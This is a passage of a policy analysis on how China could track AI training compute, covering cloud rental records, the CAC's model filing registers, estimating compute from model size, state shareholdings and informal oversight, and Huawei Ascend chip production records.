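The biggest gap is companies that own their clusters. They don't need a cloud licence unless they sell services to others, and they have no rental bills. ByteDance and Alibaba do sell cloud services, but their own model teams are not ordinary customers. Heim and colleagues want rules to cover this internal use too. They warn that a developer and a cloud company under the same owner have a strong incentive to misreport together, so they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

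Resale also hides the real user. If a broker rents 8,000 chips and sublets them, the original provider sees only the broker. MIIT told data centre companies in 2017 not to sublet internet addresses and bandwidth to other firms that sell data centre services, but a firm that resells chip-hours may not think the instruction applies to it. CAICT describes a newer business in which companies buy computing from various suppliers and sell it by the token. This adds another layer between the chips and the user.

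It is also unclear when a company that leases out bare servers, with no cloud software, needs a licence. The 2025 guidance counts model training and compute scheduling as data centre business, but CAICT, MIIT's think tank, says AI computing services are separate from data centre business under the 2015 catalogue. A company that leases out only the hardware, and leaves the customer to find a building, could argue that it is in the equipment business. Some companies that want to lease out servers, such as the energy company Nyocor, come from other industries.

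The compute rental market is becoming more concentrated, which should help officials. Huanqiu (2026) cites a forecast that the five largest lessors could have more than 60 percent of the market in 2026. A request to five companies could then cover most rented computing, though the remaining 40 percent or so would still be more than enough for a 60-day run. Sharetronic, whose server invoices drew attention after the Supermicro arrests, is among the leading independent lessors.

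A developer could also split its work among providers. If it rented 1,000 chips from each of eight providers, it would look like a medium-sized customer to all of them, but it would have to train across slow links. It would be easier to use 8,000 chips at one provider for 20 days, save the model, and then do the same at a second provider and a third. No provider would see more than a third of the run. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, since the rate would look suspicious at all three.

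Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting becomes impractical if the limit is just above the size of current models, because a developer would need more than ten large providers to build a significantly better model. That argument doesn't work for a limit as low as the draft treaty's, which a few hundred chips can reach.

The Cybersecurity Law does not require anyone to report a training run because of its size, and no other Chinese rule appears to require this of developers or providers. The amended law's new article on AI provides for stronger risk monitoring and support for computing infrastructure, but sets no threshold for training.

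### The rule that would turn records into metering

MIIT could close most of these gaps by requiring every operator with more than a set number of AI chips to send it a daily report of each named user's chip-hours by chip model, counting the operator's own staff as a user. Cloud companies already measure chip-hours to bill customers, and the 2025 guidance already calls for real-time monitoring. The new requirements would be to send the figures to the state and to include private clusters.

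MIIT could use company registration numbers to add up each company's use across providers. If the threshold were 100 chips, a developer would need more than 80 providers to keep an 8,000-chip run out of the reports. If providers reported daily, officials would learn of the run within about a day of its start. By then it would have performed roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a third of the draft treaty's limit. Officials could use chip-hours to calculate the maximum computing used, and could ask for traffic data when they needed to know whether the chips were being used for training.

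Officials would still have to link shell companies to their owners and catch false reports, perhaps by comparing reported chip-hours with electricity readings. The reporting rule would not cover Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds unless it also required customers to report.

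## Model filing and what it reveals about training

Cloud companies can often tell that a customer is training a model, but they have no routine duty to report it to the government. The internet regulator, the CAC, usually learns about a model when its developer files it, as developers must before offering a model to the Chinese public. Unlike customs, electricity and rental records, a filing describes the model itself.

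### The two registers

The CAC opened its algorithm register in March 2022, at first for recommendation algorithms such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. A company must file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It files online with the central CAC within 10 working days of starting the service, and gives details such as the type of algorithm, its purpose and the company's own assessment of it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes this filing as largely a formality.

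After the rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, the CAC built a second, much stricter register alongside the algorithm register, although the rules had seemed only to extend the existing one to chatbots and image generators. Companies with generative products now have to file in both, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. According to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the two sets of records cover most public-facing generative AI in China.

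A Guangzhou government guide sets out the steps for getting a model onto the second register. A company notifies the provincial CAC office, collects a form, tests its own model, and submits the paperwork and test accounts. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model. If they are satisfied, they pass the case to the central CAC, which does its own review and issues a filing number. If not, the company changes the model and tries again.

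A service that calls another company's filed model over the internet needs only a lighter registration, which doesn't require a safety assessment report. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, companies that fine-tune a model or run their own copy must make a full filing. By the end of 2025 the CAC had accepted 748 filings, and local offices had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Six months later the totals were 988 filings and 598 registrations.

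### What a filing contains

Under the Guangzhou guide, a company describes its model's functions, mechanism and training data. It also submits its service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling data, list of blocked keywords, test questions and safety assessment. Officials can use test accounts with and without the company's extra content filters, so they can see what the model writes by itself.

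The safety assessment draws on a national standard that took effect in November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, disclosing trade secrets and giving unreliable medical information. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk.

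The checks on training data are more useful for estimating compute, because they can show how much data a company has. A company can't use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". Under the suggested method, staff also read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and software scans at least 10 percent of the total, so the company has to know the total. If it reports that it scanned 3.6 trillion tokens of text and followed the method, officials can infer that it has no more than 36 trillion. They can also ask the company directly, because Article 19 of the 2023 rules requires companies to explain the source, scale and type of their training data to inspectors.

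### Questions about chips and the place of training

From February 2024, companies had to assess themselves against a technical document called TC260-003 when they filed, and give a result with evidence for each clause. One clause covered the supply-chain security of the chips, software and computing power they used for training and inference, mainly whether supplies would be continuous and stable. It didn't require them to report how many chips they used, how long training took or where it happened. A company that relied on smuggled Blackwells would have struggled to show a stable supply, though it could have answered that it didn't comply and explained its plans.

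The 2025 national standard dropped this clause from its requirements. Companies must keep training and inference environments separate, but they may do so with software alone, so proving the separation needn't reveal which machines did the training.

The CAC's filing form is a separate document. The Guangzhou guide doesn't mention chips or compute in its list of information for the form and supporting documents, but the list isn't exhaustive. A form that Peking University issued in May 2026 for models developed on campus goes further. Applicants must state:

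- the number of chips they used for training and who made them
- whether they used an outside cloud or server provider, its name, and whether it is foreign, private or state-owned
- where the servers are, by province in mainland China or by country or region elsewhere
- the number of tokens of Chinese text, English text and code

The university may have adapted these questions from the CAC's form. This is only a guess, because the university's form gives no source for them, but other parts of it closely follow the filing standards, including the categories of training data and the list of sensitive uses, such as medicine and automatic control. If the questions did come from the CAC's form, the CAC may already receive basic information about the chips behind hundreds of models.

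Even complete answers would not be enough to calculate compute, because the university doesn't ask for the training time or the chip model, and Nvidia's chips differ greatly in speed.

### Estimating compute from a model's size

A regulator who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can estimate its training compute without any information about chips. As with DeepSeek's V3, the calculation assumes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

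Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report.

6 × (235 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 5.1 × 10^25 operations

That is far too high, because Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model. It has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. About 22 billion parameters are active for each token, so the calculation should use that number.

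6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 operations

About 1,500 H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, could complete this training run in 90 days. The run used nearly five times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, but about a twentieth of 10^26.

A limit based on total parameters could block a model that took less compute to train and allow one that took more. Alibaba also released Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for every token. If Alibaba trained it on the same 36 trillion tokens, the training took about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, more than Alibaba used for the model with seven times as many parameters.

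The estimate also depends on what happened outside the single pass through the data.

| Assumption about Qwen3-235B-A22B | Operations |
|---|---|
| One pass through the data, active parameters only | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Two passes through the data | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| One pass, but the final run was a fifth of the whole project | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| One pass, with all parameters counted by mistake | 5.1 × 10^25 |

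The third row uses Cunningham's estimate that a final run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing. Reinforcement learning adds computing that the original dataset's figures miss, because the answers the model writes during it aren't in that dataset. A regulator who used only those figures would therefore probably underestimate the project's total computing, but would usually get the order of magnitude right for the main run.

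### Where officials could find the numbers

Officials don't need the filing to learn how many parameters many Chinese models have, because the developers have published the weights. *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues) counts 15 Chinese organisations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on the Hugging Face website since the start of 2025, compared with four American ones. Anyone can inspect these models and work out how many parameters are active. Developers often publish the number of training tokens too, as DeepSeek did for V3.

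Training compute is harder to estimate for closed models, and the public part of a filing gives little information about a model's size. Alibaba's filing notice for Qwen describes the algorithm's basic principle, how it works, where it applies and its purpose. It mentions pre-training on "massive" amounts of text but gives no figure.

Companies that want to sell shares may have to reveal more. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号* lets AI model developers without much revenue apply to list on its technology board. They must show that they lead their field by measures such as the scale and complexity of their models. But only companies that apply provide this information, and it goes to the exchange and investors.

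The register is also a poor guide to release dates, because new versions don't get their own entries. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi have one entry each, as ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out, even though their developers released several models in 2025. A developer could use ten times as much compute to train a new version without any change in the public list. Under the national standard, companies are supposed to repeat their safety assessment after an important update, but they do this in-house. The 2023 rules require companies to report changes to their algorithm filings, so the CAC may know more about updates than it publishes.

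### Models that developers don't have to file

Article 2 of the 2023 Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train its most powerful model, use it only internally and never file it. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which only about 45 percent had completed a filing, according to Bit Wise. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to put them online.

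An internal model could still leave traces in a later filing. If a developer trained a very large model, used it to write training material for a smaller one, and released only the smaller one, a calculation from the smaller model's size would miss most of the compute. But the national standard counts data that a company produced itself as "self-collected", and the company must keep records of where that data came from. An inspector who saw trillions of self-produced tokens could ask which model wrote them.

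The exemption also covers models that a company offers only abroad. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval in China. The rules also exempt services that aren't for the public, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public" fairly broadly, and that some products meant only for businesses may have to go through the process.

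The filing counts also include services built on another company's model. The 598 registered applications use models that somebody else trained, and some of the 988 full filings are for fine-tuned versions or copies of existing models. There are therefore far more filings than large training runs, and some of the largest runs may not appear in the filings.

### Filing after training has ended

Officials can't test a model until it exists, so a generative AI filing comes after the main training run. The algorithm filing can come even later, up to 10 working days after launch. If a developer started a 90-day run without telling anyone, the CAC might first learn of it months after it ended.

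Scholars disagree about how much power the CAC has even then. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many AI companies now only have to register their safety assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed mostly support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, which may go through several rounds of testing and retraining. One said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and apply again.

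A developer whose filing is refused still has the trained model and can use it internally or offer it abroad. The threat of losing the Chinese consumer market might deter a developer from exceeding a compute limit, but only if officials could tell from the filing that it had done so.

### Adding compute to the filing system

In summer 2026, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026). This was the clearest sign that year of government interest in models before release, but the talks were about who could use the models, not how much computing went into them. No published Chinese rule appears to require approval before a large training run, or extra filings specifically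 for the most capable models.

Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could easily extend its filing system to such models. Officials would need new standards but no new legal theory to make companies disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities. They could also tighten the rules on retrained models. A nonbinding government framework from September 2025 already grades AI systems by level of intelligence and scale of use.

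Hogue-Spears doesn't discuss compute, but compute would be simpler to add than dangerous capabilities, which are difficult to test. Companies already know their chip-hours, active parameters and training tokens. The CAC also often changes its procedures before the law is updated. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise.

The CAC has reasons to hesitate before adding a question about compute. In 2024 a lawyer said the agency was struggling with the number of filings and considering stricter checks for high-risk models only, and the CAC's head promised to reduce companies' compliance costs. But few companies train models using more than, say, 10^24 operations, so a question limited to those models would add little to the agency's workload or companies' costs.

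To limit training, the CAC would have to ask developers about a run before it starts. A developer could declare the planned number of active parameters and tokens, which officials could easily multiply to estimate the compute. But adding these questions to the filing form wouldn't be enough, because the rule would also have to cover internal models, which the current measures exempt. The NDRC and MIIT, which hold many of the records on data centres and chips, joined the CAC in issuing the 2023 measures and could presumably help it write a broader rule.

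They could also help the CAC check the declarations. If a developer declared a training run the size of Qwen3-235B-A22B's but kept 32,000 H100s busy for 90 days, those chips could have done about 20 times the computing it declared.

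## Party committees, state shareholdings and informal reporting

A developer that trains a model on its own chips and uses it only internally can avoid both the model registers and the cloud rules. Officials may still hear about the chips from Communist Party members on the staff, from a director chosen by a state shareholder, or from the founder, if called in for a talk by a ministry.

### Party committees in private companies

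Article 18 of China's Company Law provides for Party organisations in companies and requires companies to support their activities. The Party's constitution calls for an organisation wherever at least three full members work, and by the Party's count, 73 percent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board votes. In a private company, its formal job is to encourage the company to obey the law, lead the trade union and support the company's healthy development, and it has no general power to approve purchases.

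Party members in the company normally elect the committee, and the secretary is often a senior manager. ByteDance's secretary in 2018, Zhang Fuping, was also a vice-president and the company's editor-in-chief. When regulators closed ByteDance's joke app that April, the committee met and Zhang stressed that the company's content needed correct political guidance.

A vice-president on a company's Party committee probably knows about a large chip order, and an engineer on the committee may know what the chips are used for. But the committee answers to a higher Party body, often in the local district or development zone, and there is no public evidence that it reports on chips. Even if it did, district officials would have to realise that the information mattered and pass it up to the planning commission, the NDRC.

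Party members could be more useful as whistleblowers. An engineer in the Party who noticed an undeclared training run could report it to Party officials outside the company, although the company's own Party secretary might be the manager who ordered the run.

### The 1 percent stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba units

By 2021, state bodies had invested billions in start-ups such as Didi and Ant Group, but few if any had won a seat on the top board, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). In April that year, a state-owned company bought 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, ByteDance's main Chinese unit. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that the buyer belongs to three state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, the CAC.

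A government official, Wu Shugang, joined the unit's board as part of the deal, according to the South China Morning Post. Wu had previously supervised online commentary for the CAC. According to GW Law, his seat carries the right to chair a content safety committee, and the state shareholder can veto the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People call such stakes golden shares because they carry far more power than their size suggests.

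The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a CAC fund had also taken a 1 percent stake in Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba digital media unit, and that the unit had gained a new director. The aim was again reportedly to tighten control over content.

Cheng and Lim (2025) write in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that golden shares can also carry a veto over investment decisions. The state would learn much more about chips from such a veto, because managers would have to explain a large purchase before the vote. The rights documented at ByteDance don't include one. Sayari (2026), a corporate data company, cites media reports that the state bought its ByteDance stake in response to Washington's attempt to force a sale of TikTok, a motive that also has little to do with computing.

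The state shareholder could also learn about chips from the unit's accounts. Under Article 57 of the Company Law, any shareholder in a limited liability company can ask to inspect its account books and the vouchers behind them, including those of its wholly owned subsidiaries. The vouchers should include invoices for chips. But the right doesn't extend to the unit's parent or sister companies, so the shareholder couldn't use it to learn about chips that another part of ByteDance had bought. Anything the shareholder learned could reach the CAC quickly.

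### State investors in AI companies

Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the government had named as AI "national champions" and found that the state owned an average of 6.17 percent of each. Ten had no state equity. The average falls to 3.6 percent without the surveillance company Hikvision, which was 41.6 percent state-owned. These figures generally cover parent companies, so they leave out golden shares in subsidiaries.

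| Company or unit | State investor | Stake | Documented rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing ByteDance Technology | Company part-owned by a CAC-backed fund | 1 percent | Board seat and powers over content |
| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | CAC fund | 1 percent | Board seat |
| iFlytek | China Mobile | About 12 percent in 2021 | Board seat and a place on the strategy committee |
| DeepSeek, first round | National AI investment fund | About 0.28 percent | Voting rights |
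| DeepSeek, second round | China Mobile | About 1.3 percent, held indirectly | None reported |

The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which also develops large models, probably gives its state investor, China Mobile, the clearest view of its plans. China Mobile's representative sits on iFlytek's strategy committee, which advises on major investments and research priorities, and so should hear about a large new cluster. The head of a Shenzhen state investment company sits on a similar committee at the insurer Ping An, and Ping An said it had adopted all of the committee members' suggestions. In both cases, though, the information goes first to a state-owned company, which has no obvious duty to report it to the NDRC or the industry ministry, MIIT.

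State investment in AI developers grew in 2025. In January, the central government set up the 60 billion yuan national AI fund that later invested in DeepSeek. Between March and July, government-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai put about 2.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

The state played a smaller part in DeepSeek's first funding round than people had expected. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that founder Liang Wenfeng put in about 20 billion yuan, although earlier speculation was that the state's main chip fund would lead the round. The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan on better terms than the other outside investors, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). It bought its shares directly, could vote and could sell at any time. The others got no votes, had to keep their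 shares for five years and didn't expect board seats.

DeepSeek has no routine duty to publish information, but Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker that had invested in it through a fund, had to disclose its stake. The filing implied that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). The national fund's reported investment of 1 billion yuan for 0.28 percent implies almost the same value, which makes that report more credible.

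The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the second round, in October 2026. China Mobile and China Telecom invested through a partnership that holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent of the partnership's money, which gives it the 1.3 percent stake in DeepSeek shown in the table.

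The national fund's tiny stake may help the government learn more about DeepSeek's chips than China Mobile's larger one. The fund is a direct shareholder in a limited liability company, so it can ask to see DeepSeek's purchase records, while China Mobile has only a share of the partnership. DeepSeek could refuse if it had good reason to think the fund had an improper purpose, but refusing a state fund would be risky. The fund is also linked to the chip fund that MIIT helped create, so it could probably pass the information to the ministry.

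That right might not last, because DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai. It would first have to become a joint-stock company, in which shareholders can inspect the books only if they alone or together hold at least 3 percent. The share prospectus would make up for some of the lost access.

### Summonses, guidance and seconded officials

The most direct way for a ministry to find out about chips is to summon companies and ask. When MIIT asked companies for their purchase plans in September 2026, the answers went straight to an agency that could use them. Officials can ask a founder how many chips the company has, where they are and what it is training. But they have to think of the right questions, and a founder who gives a round number from memory may be wrong by mistake.

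Officials also steer companies through "window guidance", unwritten instructions that companies treat as more or less binding. The CAC's reported order to stop buying H20s is an example. Guidance mostly conveys what officials want, so they learn little about chips unless they ask companies to report back.

Guidance can also fail because nobody has written it down. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested in 2021 that the ride-hailing company Didi delay its New York share listing and check its data security. Didi had no formal order to wait, and it listed its shares on 30 June. The CAC announced an investigation two days later and fined Didi 8 billion yuan the following year. Other companies have probably taken informal guidance more seriously since then.

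Some local governments place their own staff with companies. In 2019 Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, assigned 100 officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba. The city said the officials would help companies solve problems and would not interfere in their business. A company that needs land or a bigger grid connection for a planned cluster has good reason to tell its assigned official about it, and the official could pass that information to the city.

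The security services have the broadest legal powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and the Data Security Law requires companies to hand over data that state security agencies need for a national security case. An agency could probably use these powers to obtain a company's complete chip inventory. But companies don't have to volunteer anything, and no published rule requires the agency to share what it learns with the NDRC.

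### Why local governments may protect companies

A city that owns part of an AI developer has a reason to withhold information from Beijing that could hurt the company. If a national cap stopped the developer's training run, the city could lose tax revenue, prestige and money on its shares. Cheng and Lim found that local governments mostly steer AI companies with subsidies and relax some rules to allow experiments. They see this as evidence that the system is more collaborative than outsiders assume. The same flexibility would let a city overlook a cluster that should have been registered.

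Local officials may falsify data or protect local factories, as some have done with air pollution. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to lower the readings, and courts later jailed them. Provinces such as Hebei also protected polluting factories until the central government sent its own inspectors.

Compute may be easier to check than pollution, because the grid companies answer to the central government rather than the city. A city could leave 32,000 chips out of its report, but it would struggle to hide the 51 megawatts they use from the grid company. Small clusters and chips in storage would be easier to hide.

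### Is being able to ask enough?

There is a strong case that Beijing doesn't need a register for the leading AI developers, because it can summon their founders. Perhaps a dozen Chinese companies can train models near the frontier, and officials could call all of them in a day. The founders have a lot to lose by lying. DeepSeek, for example, needs Beijing's permission to buy H200s, and some of its employees have had to give up their passports. Many founders also have ties to the state. Tencent's Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li have held positions in national political bodies, and Cheng and Lim cite a study in which only five of China's top 100 private companies had a founder or controller with no state ties.

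The opposing view is that knowledge gained this way is too patchy to support a limit. Liang might tell an official that DeepSeek has 20,000 H-equivalents, but officials can't add that to another founder's figure without knowing whether both have counted the same leased chips. The official may change jobs and leave no record, and a number given to a city official may never reach Beijing.

Informal knowledge is especially weak evidence to offer a foreign government. China's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 1989, lets inspectors compare written accounts of nuclear material with what is at the sites China has offered for inspection. An American inspector could similarly check a list of chips against the chips on site, but could not check a Chinese minister's assurance that the founders had promised to follow the rules.

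The two sides are partly answering different questions. A summons may be enough for Beijing to stop a particular training run at a company it already suspects. To show that nobody has exceeded a limit, Beijing would also have to know about companies it had no reason to summon.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, for about $2 billion. The timing suggests that the deal surprised Chinese officials, although none is known to have said so.

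Officials already knew of Manus. Reuters reported in March 2025 that state television had featured the company and that Beijing's city government had announced the registration of a Chinese version of its founders' earlier AI assistant. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and dismantled its operations in China, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Officials showed no public concern until 8 January 2026, after Meta's deal for Manus had closed. The commerce ministry then said it would examine the deal with other departments, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

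In March, officials called Manus's two founders to Beijing for meetings and barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026). On 27 April the NDRC's office for foreign investment security reviews ordered the companies to undo Meta's takeover of Manus. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. By August Manus had cancelled the sale and was resuming independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

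The case supports the first view on enforcement, since officials got what they wanted even after the company had moved abroad. It also supports the second view on visibility, but less clearly. Officials may not have known about the sale in time, or they may have known but not yet decided that it mattered. Fortune (2026) suggests that Manus itself may not have been especially strategic, and that Beijing acted because the company had tried so openly to shed its Chinese identity. According to Semafor, a growing number of analysts and executives think Meta and Manus mishandled the deal. If their mistake was failing to consult officials first, informal oversight had depended on the company coming forward.

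A secret training run would be harder to detect than Meta's purchase, which was public. If a 90-day run had started when the deal closed, it would have finished about a month before the NDRC's order. Officials could make Meta give the company back, but they would have to find and delete every copy of the model to undo a training run.

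## Huawei's Ascend chips and state allocation

Nvidia's production and sales records are outside China, so Chinese officials usually have to look for Nvidia chips at the border or among the buyers. Huawei and most of its current suppliers are Chinese companies, so officials can count Ascend chips at the factories before they are sold. While the chips are scarce, officials can also influence who gets them.

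### From wafer to cluster

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, prints the dies for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. Chipmakers normally process wafers in numbered lots and test every die, so SMIC should know how many wafers it made for Huawei and the yield, which is the share of dies that worked.

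Each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI. About 143 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. If 40 percent of them work, which is only an assumption, a wafer provides enough for about 28 chips. A developer would need about 64,000 Ascend 950s, or roughly 2,250 wafers, to match 32,000 H100s. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The whole cluster would therefore use little more than a day of that capacity.

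The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other factories. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are starting to produce it in quantity. A packaging company then joins the dies and memory into a finished chip. China has several large ones, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

Huawei sells some chips through partners that build their own servers, but it sells its biggest systems as complete machines. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. A developer would need about eight SuperPoDs to match 32,000 H100s, and Huawei would have to know where to deliver and install them.

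| Step | Who keeps the record | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the dies | SMIC | Wafers processed, customer, working dies |
| Making the memory | CXMT and XMC | Memory stacks shipped, customer |
| Packaging | Packaging company | Dies and stacks used, working chips, failures |
| Building servers | Huawei or a partner | Serial numbers of boards and servers |
| Sale | Seller and tax authority | Buyer, quantity, price |
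| Installation | Huawei or a partner | Site, number of chips, network layout |
| Support | Huawei | Repairs, spare parts, software problems |

Officials could check these records against each other. Suppose SMIC reported a yield of 40 percent when the true figure was 50 percent. One fifth of the working dies would be missing from the records. If the records listed a million Ascend 950s in a year, the missing dies would be enough to make another 250,000, with about as much computing power as four clusters of 32,000 H100s each.

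If SMIC tried to conceal extra Ascend chips, the memory makers' records could expose them, because the 950DT, the version with HBM, needs four stacks per chip in its smaller configuration. To avoid this, SMIC would need a memory maker's help or a hidden stockpile of HBM. The records are less useful for detecting extra 950PRs, which probably use memory closer to the kind found in phones and laptops. It is unclear whether any ministry collects all these records.

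### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Many older Ascend chips contain foreign parts, so Chinese factory records can't account for them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers containing these dies for about $500 million through a shell company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

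The Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and the 910C contains two. The 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would need 1.9 million dies, or about 2.4 million if packaging ruined a fifth of them. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have been enough for all of these chips. SMIC also made some of the dies, but an official relying on SMIC's records would have missed a large part of Huawei's production.

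Memory has the same problem. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. They also say smugglers later sent HBM to China inside non-functional chips.

Customs should have declarations for legal HBM imports, though probably not for all the smuggled HBM. Without records of HBM stocks, officials would struggle to explain Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 chips with HBM that year, but that Chinese factories will supply enough HBM for only 240,000.

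Huawei must know how many foreign dies and stacks it has left, and the government could ask it. Showing those records to American inspectors would be harder, because the records might reveal who the intermediaries were. The government could offer to show them only the records of new production. That would become more useful once the foreign stock had run out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026.

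### How many chips Huawei can make

ChinaTalk counts Ascend chips equal to about 701,000 H100e, or 39 percent of its estimate for all chips inside China. About 499,000 of that comes from 910Cs and 202,000 from 910Bs.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of about 23 million H100s that year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range.

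| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column uses rounded conversion rates, so it adds up to slightly less than 880,000. Chips with foreign memory account for more than two fifths of the total. The figures for smuggled memory are very uncertain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate speculative.

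Patel and colleagues give a much higher estimate of how many processors China can make. They expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, and calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs (nearly 4 million H100e) in 2026 if it had enough memory. But they expected CXMT to produce only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

The two forecasts for Chinese HBM are therefore close. The gap between 300,000 chips and Epoch AI's 1.5 million comes mostly from the 950PR and from foreign memory that lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR to use it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt, when memory speed matters less than when the model writes the answer.

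Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, still around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. A very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production gives 12 to 18 million in 2030. By then the main limit would probably be the processors themselves, because SMIC can't buy the machines it needs to print circuits as fine as TSMC's.

Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030 and to reach a much higher density in 2031. Large stacks are difficult to make because every layer has to work. Epoch AI calculates that if the defect rate allowed half of two-layer phone processors to work, only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks the size of the largest AI dies would work.

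### Who decides where the chips go

Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (November 2025) reported in *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* that the authorities had begun intervening in how SMIC distributed its output. Citing people familiar with the matter, they said officials were trying to give priority to Huawei.

That is evidence about which chip designer gets factory capacity, but it doesn't show that officials decide which AI developer gets the finished chips. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* claims more broadly that officials were overseeing allocation of the remaining high-end chips. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* describes rationing at the factory. Both articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they add no independent evidence.

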